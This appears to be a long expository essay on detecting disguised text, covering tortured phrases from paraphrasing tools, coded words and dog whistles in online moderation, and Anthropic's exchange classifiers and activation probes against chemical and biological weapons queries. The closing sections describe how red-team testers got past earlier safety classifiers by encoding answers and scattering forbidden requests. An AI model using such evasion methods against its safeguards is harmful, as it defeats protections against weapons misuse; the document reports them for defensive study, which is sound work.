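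Plagiarism checkers matched less text as the share of changed words rose. *A Cohesive Distillation Architecture for Neural Language Models* (2023) reports that when SpinnerChief tried to change every fourth word, Turnitin still matched 74% of the text on average and PlagScan 19%. When it tried to change every second word, the figures fell to 50% and 3%. After SpinBot, they were 31% and 1%. Even Turnitin, the better of the two checkers, therefore missed much of the copied text, though a 31% match would probably still make a teacher look more closely.

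Wahle and colleagues trained several models to detect whether software has rewritten a paragraph, without needing the original for comparison. They used about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs for training, roughly half of them spun by SpinBot. The best model, Longformer, a language model that can handle long texts, scored 99.7% on paragraphs from SpinBot and 71.6% on those from SpinnerChief. (The measure is the micro-averaged F1 score, which equals the share of correct answers when there are only two options.) Human evaluators scored 78.4% for SpinBot and 65.6% for SpinnerChief.

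The gap between the two spinners is a reason to treat the near-perfect figure with caution. The classifier was trained only on SpinBot's output, and much of what it learned seems to be specific to that program. SpinnerChief also changes fewer words at its weaker setting, which leaves less for the classifier to detect. In later work, Wahle trained models to recognise specific kinds of paraphrase, such as a change of word or of sentence structure. The models reached 89.6% accuracy on plagiarism from Wikipedia, but only 66.5% on plagiarism from scientific papers, where people reached 55.7%.

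### Finding the traces

A classifier like Longformer labels a whole paragraph without indicating what is wrong with it. An editor who suspects fraud needs something more specific to check, such as tortured phrases.

The simplest way to detect word substitution is to collect tortured phrases and search for them. The Problematic Paper Screener, a free service that Cabanac and colleagues launched in 2021, searches about 130 million scientific articles this way. By early 2025, according to Clausse and colleagues, its list contained 6,545 phrases, and it had flagged 18,582 documents. Publishers had retracted only about 2,900 of those documents.

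The list is a blocklist and has the usual weaknesses of one, but it works unusually well here because spinners are repetitive. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) cites an earlier finding that about 94% of the vocabulary in such tools doesn't regularly change, so the same odd phrases recur. Unlike "idiot" or "dies", a phrase such as "counterfeit consciousness" also has almost no innocent use in a computer science paper.

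Some phrases have innocent uses, so the search needs extra conditions for them. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, describes a program that looks for patterns instead of exact phrases. For example, it counts "profound learning" only if "deep learning" also appears in the article. The researchers compared it with the Screener on articles from the publisher Hindawi and checked 200 results. The two programs agreed on 100 of these. Of the rest, 48 were false positives, mostly because of how the database handles special characters and figures, and 52 were false negatives, partly because the new program skipped tables, figures and references. The 100 agreements don't prove that 100 papers were fraudulent, since both programs rely on the same list.

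An abbreviation can also reveal a replaced phrase. When a spinner turns "World Trade Organization (WTO)" into "World Exchange Association (WTO)", the abbreviation no longer matches the words. The study of the humanities and social sciences used such mismatches to search for unlisted phrases. In a repository of 87,233 documents, the software flagged 9,322 for mismatched abbreviations. Clausse and colleagues had checked 5,048 of these results by hand and found only five further documents that looked problematic. Most of the results they checked were false positives, many of them foreign institutions such as the French research centre CNRS, whose English name doesn't match its French initials.

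**Embedding comparison.** Martel and colleagues wanted to find unlisted tortured phrases without relying on abbreviations. They first tested the idea that the words in a genuine term are more closely related than the words in a tortured phrase. They calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the words in each phrase, which averaged 0.289 for genuine terms and 0.136 for tortured phrases.

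The difference is real but of little use for judging a single phrase, because the scores vary so much (standard deviations of 0.201 and 0.157). If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold halfway between the two averages would misjudge about a third of the phrases in each group. The method also ignores the rest of the sentence, where much of the evidence is.

**Masked-word prediction.** The more successful method hides one word at a time and has SciBERT, a masked language model trained on scientific papers, predict it from the surrounding words. In "We trained an artificial ___ system", SciBERT should give "intelligence" a high probability and "consciousness" a very low one. Martel and colleagues looked at the actual word's probability, its rank among the model's predictions, and the model's overall uncertainty. Probability and rank worked about equally well.

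At first, the method found about 80% of the tortured words, but only about a third of the words it flagged were tortured. The researchers then judged whole noun phrases and flagged a phrase if any word in it looked wrong. This makes sense because a phrase can be tortured even if a spinner leaves one of its words unchanged. Recall (the share of tortured phrases found) rose to 0.87, and precision (the share of flagged phrases that were tortured) rose to 0.61.

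The method's precision was 0.61, so about four in ten of the phrases it flagged were legitimate. It flagged "brain tumor", for example, but missed "convoluted neural system". The researchers drew their test sentences from a collection in which about half the paragraphs were spun. Spun text is much rarer in the scientific literature, so a larger share of the flags there would be wrong. Martel and colleagues suggest using the method to find candidates for the Screener's list, with experts deciding which ones to add.

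**Restoring the original.** Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, go a step further and try to recover the term that the spinner replaced. Their program also starts with SciBERT. It gives each phrase the score

S = (1/N) × [ln P(t₁) + … + ln P(t_N)],

where N is the number of words or word pieces in the phrase and P(tᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to each one when it is hidden. Suppose a phrase has two words with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00002. Their logarithms are about −9.2 and −10.8, so the score is −10. Scores for genuine scientific terms clustered around −4.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 90. Most tortured phrases scored below −9. The program flags anything below −8, or about 1 in 3,000.

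It then searches a collection of genuine papers for the document whose embedding is closest to that of the suspect text, and finds the closest sentence in that document. If the similarity is below 0.45, it stops. Otherwise, it compares the flagged phrase with every run of one to five words in that sentence and proposes the closest match if the similarity is at least 0.60. In one example, "malignant growth cell lines" scored −11.2. The program found a sentence about "cancer cell lines" with a similarity of 0.52 and restored the word "cancer".

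The program restored the right term in 71 of 300 test sentences (23.67%). SciBERT alone, without a source, restored none. It flagged "colossal data" as odd but suggested "huge data" instead of "big data". The researchers take this as proof that restoration requires the source.

The researchers made the test easier by supplying the correct source document for each sentence. A real search would sometimes fail to find the source, or the collection might not contain it. In a separate test on 50 pairs of documents, spun sentences had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.55 with their originals, so the cut-off of 0.45 would have rejected some true matches. Maiti and colleagues also present as a success that the program traced "synthetic cognition" back to "intelligence demonstrated", which is a fragment of some sentence about artificial intelligence rather than the term itself. Even a failed restoration can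 be useful if the program finds the right source, because an editor can then compare the two texts directly, which provides better evidence of plagiarism than a probability.

### Fluent rewriting and innocent oddities

All of these methods depend on clumsy replacements. A spinner that works word by word doesn't treat "artificial intelligence" as a name, whereas a large language model, trained on many uses of the term, will normally leave it alone. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that language models may paraphrase better than spinners do, and Maiti and colleagues expect fixed lists of phrases to cope badly with the output of newer models. By October 2023, the Screener had flagged 11,945 papers, 1,278 of them published that year, so the old traces had not disappeared. But we can't tell from this count how many other papers a language model had rewritten without leaving a tortured phrase.

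Replaced words are harder to detect in ordinary conversation, even when the spinner is clumsy. A wrong word stands out in scientific writing because so many of the terms are fixed, though Clausse and colleagues found the vocabulary of the social sciences less standardised. A film forum has hardly any fixed terms. "The captain perishes in the last scene" is a normal English sentence, so SciBERT or any similar model would have no basis for flagging it. A code word that people choose themselves may also leave no trace, because they can pick one that fits the sentence.

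Any trace is evidence, but not proof, that something altered the text. Someone may have written in their own language and used poor translation software. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper about fraudulent research and data visualisation, quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expected the Screener to flag it and trusted the human check that follows to clear it. Flagging a paper for quoting such phrases is the same mistake that hate speech classifiers make with counter-speech, and the remedy in both cases is to look at how the writer uses the words.

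In July 2025, Springer Nature announced in *Springer Nature expands its portfolio of research integrity tools* (2025) that it had begun to scan submissions with a tool based on the Screener's list. If the tool finds "a number of" tortured phrases in a manuscript, the publisher withdraws the submission without waiting for a human check. That may be defensible for a journal, since disguising copied text is misconduct and a paper full of tortured phrases is unfit to publish anyway.

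An online platform has no comparable reason to punish people for altering text. A member of the film forum who isn't confident in English might run a harmless post through rewriting software, and the result could look more suspicious than a spoiler typed by hand. The forum could use traces of rewriting to choose which posts to examine more closely, but it would still have to read each one to know whether it gives away the ending.

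## Working out what a coded word stands for

A well-chosen code word leaves no odd phrase for a detector to flag, so the detector has to work out what the word refers to. The second premise of the argument for judging meaning is that a detector can have access to whatever readers use to work this out. This is most plausible for codes that a community uses in public, since newcomers often learn them by reading other people's posts, and software can read the same posts. Codes that people agree on in private are harder for a detector to work out.

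### Synonyms, codes and dog whistles

If an online forum bans the resale of concert tickets, some members may keep selling them under other names. They might call a ticket a "pass", a near-synonym that anyone understands. They might write that they are "helping a fan out", a euphemism (a milder or vaguer expression for something people would rather not name). Or they might agree to call tickets "muffins", a code word.

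Ticket sellers could also use a dog whistle, a phrase with one meaning for insiders and an innocent one for everyone else. Most members might read "Saturday is for the real fans" as enthusiasm, while regular buyers understand that tickets are available. Outsiders can tell that "two muffins, row F" is odd, but the dog whistle makes complete sense to them, so they have no reason to look for a second message. The seller can also deny having meant anything else.

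Researchers don't always separate these categories. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses "euphemism" for any ordinary-sounding word with a secret meaning, so most of its euphemisms are code words in the sense used here. Groups also have slang that isn't meant to hide anything. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), a study of the vocabulary of extremist forums, points out that members may use such slang in harmless conversations just to show that they belong. A post that contains a group's slang is therefore not necessarily harmful.

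### Filling the gap

Zhu and colleagues' method needs only a large collection of unlabeled posts and a list of literal terms for the forbidden subject. The ticket forum's moderators might list "tickets", "wristbands" and "parking permits" without knowing that sellers say "muffins".

The software first finds every sentence that contains a listed term and hides the term:

- Selling two ___ for Saturday, row F.
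- The ___ wouldn't scan at the gate.
- Why are ___ so hard to find?

A masked language model, which the researchers trained further on posts from the same source, then predicts the missing word. If none of the listed terms is among the model's five most likely words, the software discards the sentence as uninformative. It would probably discard the third sentence, because "jobs", "friends" and many other words fit equally well.

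The software now looks for other words that fit the remaining gaps. It gives each word *c* in the model's vocabulary the score

w(c) = Σ P(c | m),

which is the sum, over all the remaining sentences *m*, of the probability that *c* is the hidden word. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

| Candidate | Row F sentence | Gate sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| seats | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
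| muffins | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| sandwiches | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

In ordinary English, "muffins" would score no better than "sandwiches". It scores well here because the model's data includes forum posts such as "Two muffins left, row C". But "seats" scores highest, although it is a related word rather than a code word, so a person still has to check the list.

The software next has to identify which literal term "muffins" replaces. It collects all the sentences that contain "muffins" and hides the word. One classifier discards sentences unrelated to the forbidden subject, like "I baked ___ for the office". A second classifier selects the listed term that best fits each remaining sentence. The researchers could train both without human labels because the hidden words served as the labels. If the second classifier chose "tickets" for 45 of 60 sentences, "wristbands" for 10 and "parking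 permits" for 5, the software would report a 75% probability that "muffins" means tickets.

Combining many sentences matters because one is often not enough to identify the meaning. "Two ___ for Saturday" could refer to wristbands, but another sentence that mentions the row number of a ___ would rule them out. Earlier methods mostly compared word embeddings and gave each word a single embedding for all its uses. If "muffin" usually refers to food on the forum, its embedding ends up near "cake", and the coded meaning is lost.

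### Results in 2021

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on posts about drugs, weapons and sex. The drug posts came from 46 Reddit forums and dated from 2008 to 2017. The researchers checked the drug results against a slang list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, and the other results against online slang dictionaries. The table compares their method with the best of the alternatives they tried, which included word embeddings, sentiment analysis and simplified versions of their own method.

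| | Drugs | Weapons | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1.27 million | 0.31 million | 2.89 million |
| Correct among the top 10 candidates | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Best alternative | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Correct among the top 100 candidates | 36% | 20% | 19% |
| Best alternative | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| Right literal term as first guess | 20% | 33% | 32% |
| Best alternative | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| Random guess | 3% | 11% | 8% |

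These results were good for the time, but the first guess at a word's meaning was still wrong in at least two thirds of cases. The figures for finding candidates are probably a little too low because the reference lists were incomplete. When the researchers looked at ten supposed false positives for drugs, they considered only five to be real mistakes. They couldn't measure how many code words the method missed.

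They also replaced literal terms with their code words and scored both versions with Perspective. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 for sentences about sex and from 0.21 to 0.18 for drugs, and barely changed for weapons. The drug sentences scored low even in plain words, presumably because asking about heroin isn't abusive, so this test is weak evidence about evasion.

The method did much worse in an early trial on hate speech. The second classifier needs a definite literal term to choose, and a drug name normally refers to one drug. Zhu and colleagues suspected the results were worse because people on the hate speech forums used slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swearing.

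Dog whistles are harder still. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave several programs a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had them search for the rest. Zhu and colleagues' method scored no more than 1.14 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The comparison was not entirely fair to the method, because Sasse and colleagues hid known dog whistles instead of literal terms and used ready-made models without training them on each collection. But the method itself can propose only single words from the model's vocabulary, and many dog whistles are phrases.

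Sasse and colleagues' own program, EarShot, looks for posts whose embeddings are close to those of posts with known dog whistles. In one version, a language model then lists any dog whistles it identifies in those posts. With one small Llama model, this version found 60% of the missing dog whistles in a collection of seven million tweets, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were right. A more selective version got about 10% of its suggestions right but found only 1.5% of the missing dog whistles. A moderation team would have to either read a very long list of suggestions or miss nearly all of these dog whistles.

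### What language models add

Large language models are trained on a great deal of slang, and they can explain a word in a sentence instead of choosing from a list. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Given a few examples, Google's Gemini correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 87% of the time, picked out the right phrase 76% of the time and defined it correctly 74% of the time. Paid volunteers from the general public scored 67%, 49% and 47%. The volunteers weren't the dog whistles' intended audience, who might have scored higher.

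De Kock and colleagues tested how much examples help. They collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. They then asked Llama-3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to define words that members use in a special way, and experts on these groups judged 300 definitions for each forum and setting. The model got 44.7% of the Incels words right when given only the word and a general explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when given ten posts containing the word and fuller instructions that named the forum and its ideology.

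This is the best evidence for the second premise in the case of public codes, because most of the model's improvement came from text that newcomers to the forum could also read. For Stormfront, the figure with ten posts was lower, at 73.5%. Its members use more acronyms and symbols, and the sentence around an acronym may show roughly what it refers to but not what the letters stand for.

When the task was to decide whether a word was special to the group, most models found more of the group's words if they saw example posts, but they also mislabelled more ordinary ones. De Kock and colleagues think that naming the forum as the source may have made the models more likely to mislabel ordinary words. The best F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) on this task was 80%, for Incels. Members of that forum often build new words from a few familiar parts, and without those words the score fell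 to 71%.

More recent models don't seem to have solved the problem. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators label 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts from October 2025 or later for *Beyond Surface Forms*. The annotators marked any indirect or coded expression, including code words, emoji, acronyms and algospeak (substitutes people adopt because they fear automated filters). About 45% of the posts contained at least one such expression, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 55% of the time.

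| Method | Posts judged correctly | Coded expressions found |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of word embeddings | 52% | – |
| Best conventional classifier | 68% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 with a guide to coding | 84% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the guide | 83% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 with the guide | 83% | 59% |

The guide describes eleven ways to hide a meaning, such as giving an existing word a new sense or describing a thing without naming it. It is attractive for moderation because it contains no list of current codes to keep up to date. With the guide, GPT-5.4 found more of the coded expressions, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. Narrower guides from earlier research sometimes made the models less accurate than they were with no guide. For implicit hate speech in Chinese and English, *Cracking the Code* (2025)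 reports a similar benefit from giving models a description of the types of coding involved.

Even the best combination missed about a third of the coded expressions. The annotators looked for indirect language whether or not it broke a rule, so moderators wouldn't necessarily miss a third of the harm. The researchers searched for likely codes when choosing posts, which made codes much more common in this collection than on either platform as a whole. The models' precision would therefore be lower in ordinary use.

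The tradeoff between missing codes and flagging text that isn't coded also appears in other languages. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), whose title translates a code from Chinese online reviews, reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash found the largest share of coded reviews but with reduced precision. A small Qwen model had the highest precision.

Large models may also be unnecessary for some of this work. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) describes a small specialised model that identified code words for drugs and weapons more cheaply and accurately than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, so the comparison is better evidence of the difference in cost than of what current language models can do.

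### Experts and automated search

Since 2022, a team at American University in Washington has combined software with human experts to find coded antisemitism. Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection*. Software picks out expressions that are distinctive of particular posts, then removes ungrammatical and already known ones. A language model compares the contexts of the remaining expressions with those of known antisemitic terms. The software discards expressions whose contexts are too different or that openly mention Jewish subjects, and people check the rest.

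Kikkisetti and colleagues ran a small test to show that knowing the codes is useful, using 132 posts, of which 95 were antisemitic. A detector that read whole sentences had a precision of 90% and a recall of 83%. Another that focused on known coded terms had a precision of 73% and a recall of 97%. The researchers report that flagging a post if either detector flagged it raised precision to 92% and recall to 100%.

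These figures can't all be right. The coded-term detector must have wrongly flagged about 34 of the 37 harmless posts to get its results. Flagging every post that either detector flags would keep all of those false alarms, so the combined precision couldn't be above about 74%. The coded-term detector was hardly better than flagging every post, which would have had a precision of 72%. It is still plausible that the two kinds of evidence complement each other, but this experiment doesn't support that idea.

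*Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*, by Melillo, Emami and colleagues, describes a contest between people and software that the same team held in early 2024. The team collected 47,186 posts from lightly moderated sites by searching for 24 known terms. Three researchers looked for new terms by reading samples of up to 100 posts per known term. A fourth used only software, and in a mixed pair, one member checked the terms the software proposed. The software-only entry contained 815 terms, and the three human readers kept 129 of them after a quick review. Melillo and colleagues concluded that each group found valuable terms and that neither people nor software could replace the other.

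The mixed pair had less time for analysis and only one human coder, so the contest can't show which arrangement works best. It does show how the work might be divided, with software going through all the posts, which the readers couldn't do, and people rejecting the five in six suggestions that aren't worth keeping. In The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* (2026), three of the team's professors argue that machines alone can't understand slang or context. That is too strong, given how well Llama-3.3 defined words from the Incels forum. But the model had experts' instructions and a list of words that experts had already identified as the group's own, so its success doesn't show that a model could do the whole job unaided.

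Codes also reach audiences much larger than the groups that invent them. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe studied comments under one TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe collected comments by hand and sorted them into praise for Musk, responses in other languages, comments that divided insiders from outsiders, and far-right coded language. The codes included emoji, numbers and symbols, and some commenters used them to glorify or call for violence.

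They chose the video because so many people had reacted to it, so it isn't evidence of how common such codes are on TikTok. The comments also can't show whether TikTok would have removed the same messages in plain words. Some users explained the codes to others in the comments, which is the most useful observation for detection. People who want to recruit strangers have to teach them the vocabulary, and the platform can read those explanations too.

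### New codes and old words

Public codes change over time. According to the American University team, new antisemitic terms tend to start with a few influential people, and then a community adopts or drops them. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users can replace a code word once others recognise it. A detector trained on older terms may therefore be of little use against new ones. Sasse and colleagues found that the newest dog whistles were among the hardest to discover, and that their best systems usually returned older, better-known ones.

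The usual reply is to keep updating the detector. A platform could repeat an automated search every month, have experts review the candidates, and add the confirmed ones to the detector. It could also continue training the detector on recent posts. When de Kock and colleagues continued training a language model on posts from the two extremist forums, its scores for judging how radical a text was rose by up to 5.2 points. Training on posts from an unrelated ideology often helped too, so some of what the model learned was probably more general than one group's vocabulary.

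Updating always leaves a delay, because software needs to see a word before it can learn it. With a single post about muffins, Zhu and colleagues' method has almost nothing to combine. More examples helped de Kock and colleagues' model for the same reason, and a single one could mislead it. But if a seller changes the code from "muffins" to "pencils" overnight, some buyers will be confused too, unless the rest of the post makes the meaning clear. "Two pencils for Saturday, row F" does, and a capable language model could probably understand it the first time. Zhu and colleagues also argue that anyone who changes the surrounding words to avoid detection risks becoming unintelligible to the intended audience, but they had no posts with which to test this.

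The evidence on entirely new codes is thin. Firoozfar and colleagues included unfamiliar search terms in the test of their conventional classifiers, which labeled 68% of posts correctly. The large language models did better, but many of the codes may have been in their training data, even though the posts were recent.

Coded uses of a word are also hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. In the American University contest, one of the 24 search terms was an antisemitic code word that was also the name of a video-calling app. It brought in 45% of all the posts, and the great majority of those were about the app. All three groups soon gave up on that part of the data. Adding such a word to a blocklist would mostly block ordinary posts.

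The alternative is to judge each use in its sentence. Kruk and colleagues gave models a dog whistle, its hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing it, and asked which sentences used it as a code. GPT-4 did best. To assemble 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and the US Congress, the researchers repeated the question up to five times and kept only the judgements that stayed the same. Discarding doubtful cases is sensible for building a collection, but a moderation system has to do something with every post. The method also requires someone to know the hidden meaning already, so it can't replace the search for new codes.

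Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many posts when the coded use is rare. Suppose 10,000 posts mention muffins and 100 of them are about tickets. A detector that judged 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 ticket sales and 495 posts about baking, so only 16% of its flags would be right. The forum could send the flagged posts to a moderator, but it couldn't reasonably delete them all automatically.

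Some sentences don't contain enough evidence to show what a coded word stands for. *ToxiFrench* (2025) cites a short French comment saying that something is no more expensive than teachers and people of a certain European nationality. Some online groups use this nationality's name sarcastically for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini took the comment as a remark about prices, and the study suggests that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have done the same.

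## Meaning and intent that depend on context

A detector may decode every code word correctly and still misclassify a post, because readers also use information that isn't in the text, such as who wrote the post, what it replies to, or what two people agreed last week. The second premise of the argument for judging meaning holds only if the detector has that information too.

### A threat, a quotation and a joke

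Suppose the sentence "You'll be sorry you came on Saturday" appears three times on a football forum. An angry fan sends it to a referee. The referee then reposts it to show what people write to her before matches. A supporter sends it to an old friend whose team is likely to lose.

In each case the sentence means that the person addressed will regret coming, but the writers' intentions differ, and the effects on readers may differ too.

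| Post | What the author intends | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fan to referee | To frighten her | She stays at home, or she never opens the message |
| Referee to the forum | To report a threat | Members support her, or someone sends her another one |
| Supporter to friend | To tease him | He laughs, or a stranger takes it seriously and reports it |

The forum has to decide whether each rule is about meaning, intent or effect. A rule against spoilers is about meaning, since a post can give away the ending whether or not its author intended to. A rule against threats is largely about intent, and a rule against distressing other members is about effect. A detector that checks posts before they appear can only predict their effects. It also can't observe intent, but the thread and earlier messages between the two accounts may provide evidence of it.

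A detector that perfectly reversed a word substitution would still have only the plain sentence about Saturday, which could be any of the three posts. Detectors can also err when no context is missing. Perspective misjudged most of the counter-speech in HateCheck, although the sentences themselves made clear that the writer objected.

### Codes that two people agree in private

An online quiz forbids players from sharing answers. Two players agree by phone that "Lovely weather here" will mean "true" and "Bit chilly here" will mean "false". During the quiz, one of them posts "Lovely weather here" in the public chat to pass on an answer, while dozens of other people post the same words because the sun is out.

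A detector that receives only the text gets the same input whether the sentence comes from people discussing the weather or from cheats, so it must give the same verdict. It will either wrongly flag the people discussing the weather or miss the cheats. A larger model or more training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two uses.

The detector's verdict is a function D(x) of the text x alone, so if x is innocent in one context and forbidden in another, the detector must get one of them wrong. If a share p of the posts with this wording are coded, the lowest error rate that any text-only detector can reach on them is the smaller of p and 1 − p. When one post in 1,000 is coded, the detector makes the fewest mistakes by passing them all, including the coded ones. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about encrypted answers uses similar reasoning, with a secret key in place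 of the telephone call.

If the detector is also given context k, its verdict becomes D(x, k). This helps only if k differs between the innocent and the coded uses. The quiz organiser might notice that one player mentions the weather just before each answer is due, and that the other player then always gives the same answer. This behaviour would be good evidence of cheating, even if the organiser never worked out which remark meant "true".

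This is a real but fairly narrow limit on the second premise, since it applies when the whole message is in code and the detector has no access to the agreement. When software replaces a few words in a finished text, the rest of the text usually narrows down the meaning, as "row F" did for the ticket sellers' muffins. A private code is useful mainly to people who already trust each other and want to coordinate, and moderating public text is a poor way to stop them.

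### Judging an answer with its prompt

A user who wants a chatbot to write in code usually has to explain the code in the conversation, which the provider can read. For example, the answer "The gardener retires in the last scene" reveals very little on its own, but it is a spoiler if the user and the chatbot agreed earlier that "the gardener" means the captain and "retires" means dies. An exchange classifier receives the prompt as well as the answer, so it has the same context as the user.

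Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built such a classifier to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier design that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced. That design used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Its developers anticipated codes and trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set one up. But if the prompt classifier missed an attempt, the answer classifier received only the coded answer, like the detector in the quiz.

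Testers found two general ways past the earlier design. They got the model to disguise its answers, sometimes so that nobody could understand them without the prompt, and they scattered forbidden requests through harmless material so that the prompt classifier didn't recognise them.

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier scores the prompt and the answer so far again after each batch of new tokens (words or pieces of words). If the score passes the threshold, the service stops the answer. Checking during generation also helps with scattered requests, because the model often has to put the pieces together to reply, which makes the request easier to recognise. The researchers ran the kind of classifier they already used for prompts on the whole exchange, without needing a special training method.

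Stopping an answer partway depends on ordinary engineering as well as the classifier. During tests of the earlier design, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

A user who disguises text to get past the classifier may also receive a much worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the testers' methods to Claude Opus 4 and gave it GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. But neither method produced answers that depended on the prompt for their meaning, so the figures don't show how that kind of disguise affects accuracy.

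### How much the prompt helped

To compare the designs, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for methods that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and a language model judged this using a scoring guide.

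Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system (about 19 per million) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (about 9 per million). Four of the methods that beat the earlier system worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported taking 27 hours on average. Only one method that beat the exchange classifier did so on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

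The counts are too small to prove much. If the two systems were equally hard to beat and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random across all the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models. The earlier one protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the later one protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this matters much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

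A bigger problem for the comparison may be model size. The earlier system used a small internal model to read answers, while the exchange classifier was based on the larger Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement could have come from the better model and not from reading the prompt. The argument from private codes is still a good reason to expect the prompt to help, and the test results are consistent with it.

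The test also concerned meaning much more than intent. Anthropic's rule restricts certain information about weapons regardless of who asks for it, so the classifier rarely has to determine why someone wants it. A prompt is weaker evidence of intent than of meaning. One user who asks for a threatening letter "for my novel" may be a novelist, while another may send the letter to a neighbour. If they type the same words, the exchange classifier receives the same input and must treat them alike.

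### Reducing the cost

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier system because a larger model had to read every answer. Sharma and colleagues had reported that their classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model they protected.

Anthropic's first remedy used two classifiers. The first checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the second, which is more accurate but takes roughly three times as much compute. The first classifier can't block anything by itself, so the developers can set it to flag exchanges readily without annoying many users. The average compute per exchange is about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what it would be if the second classifier checked every exchange. However, the second classifier never checks harmful exchanges that the first one misses.

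The total cost fell by a factor of 5.4. An updated version of the accurate classifier accounted for a factor of three, and the two-stage design accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The second remedy was to use calculations that the protected model makes anyway. While it writes, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

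z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The function σ then turns z into a score, as in the invented classifier that looked for "idiot". But the probe's inputs are activations, which already reflect the conversation so far because the model uses it to choose its next word. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

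Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult for two reasons. First, one odd token can produce a high value of z, so the researchers averaged z over 16 consecutive tokens. Second, people or software label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every point in it. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one might later turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5, because half of the answers containing it are labeled "harmful".

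To avoid this, the researchers gave each position t in an answer the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z),

where zₜ is the averaged value and the sum runs over all positions in the answer. Suppose the averaged values at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. The third position gets 99.8% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly affects the training. If the whole answer was in fact harmless, the same weighting penalises the probe heavily for its confident mistake at the third position.

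In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's z to 0.45 times the classifier's z. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, which would explain why the combination beat either one alone.

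| System | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Relative cost | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 18.7 (13 found) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 8.8 (2 found) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Opus 4 | 8.8 (5 found) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1 (1 found) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost fell greatly, and nothing in these results suggests that Anthropic weakened protection to achieve this. But no system was unbeatable. With automated tools and a lot of effort, experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked on the two-stage system across the whole range of questions. Nobody found such methods in the tests of the final system.

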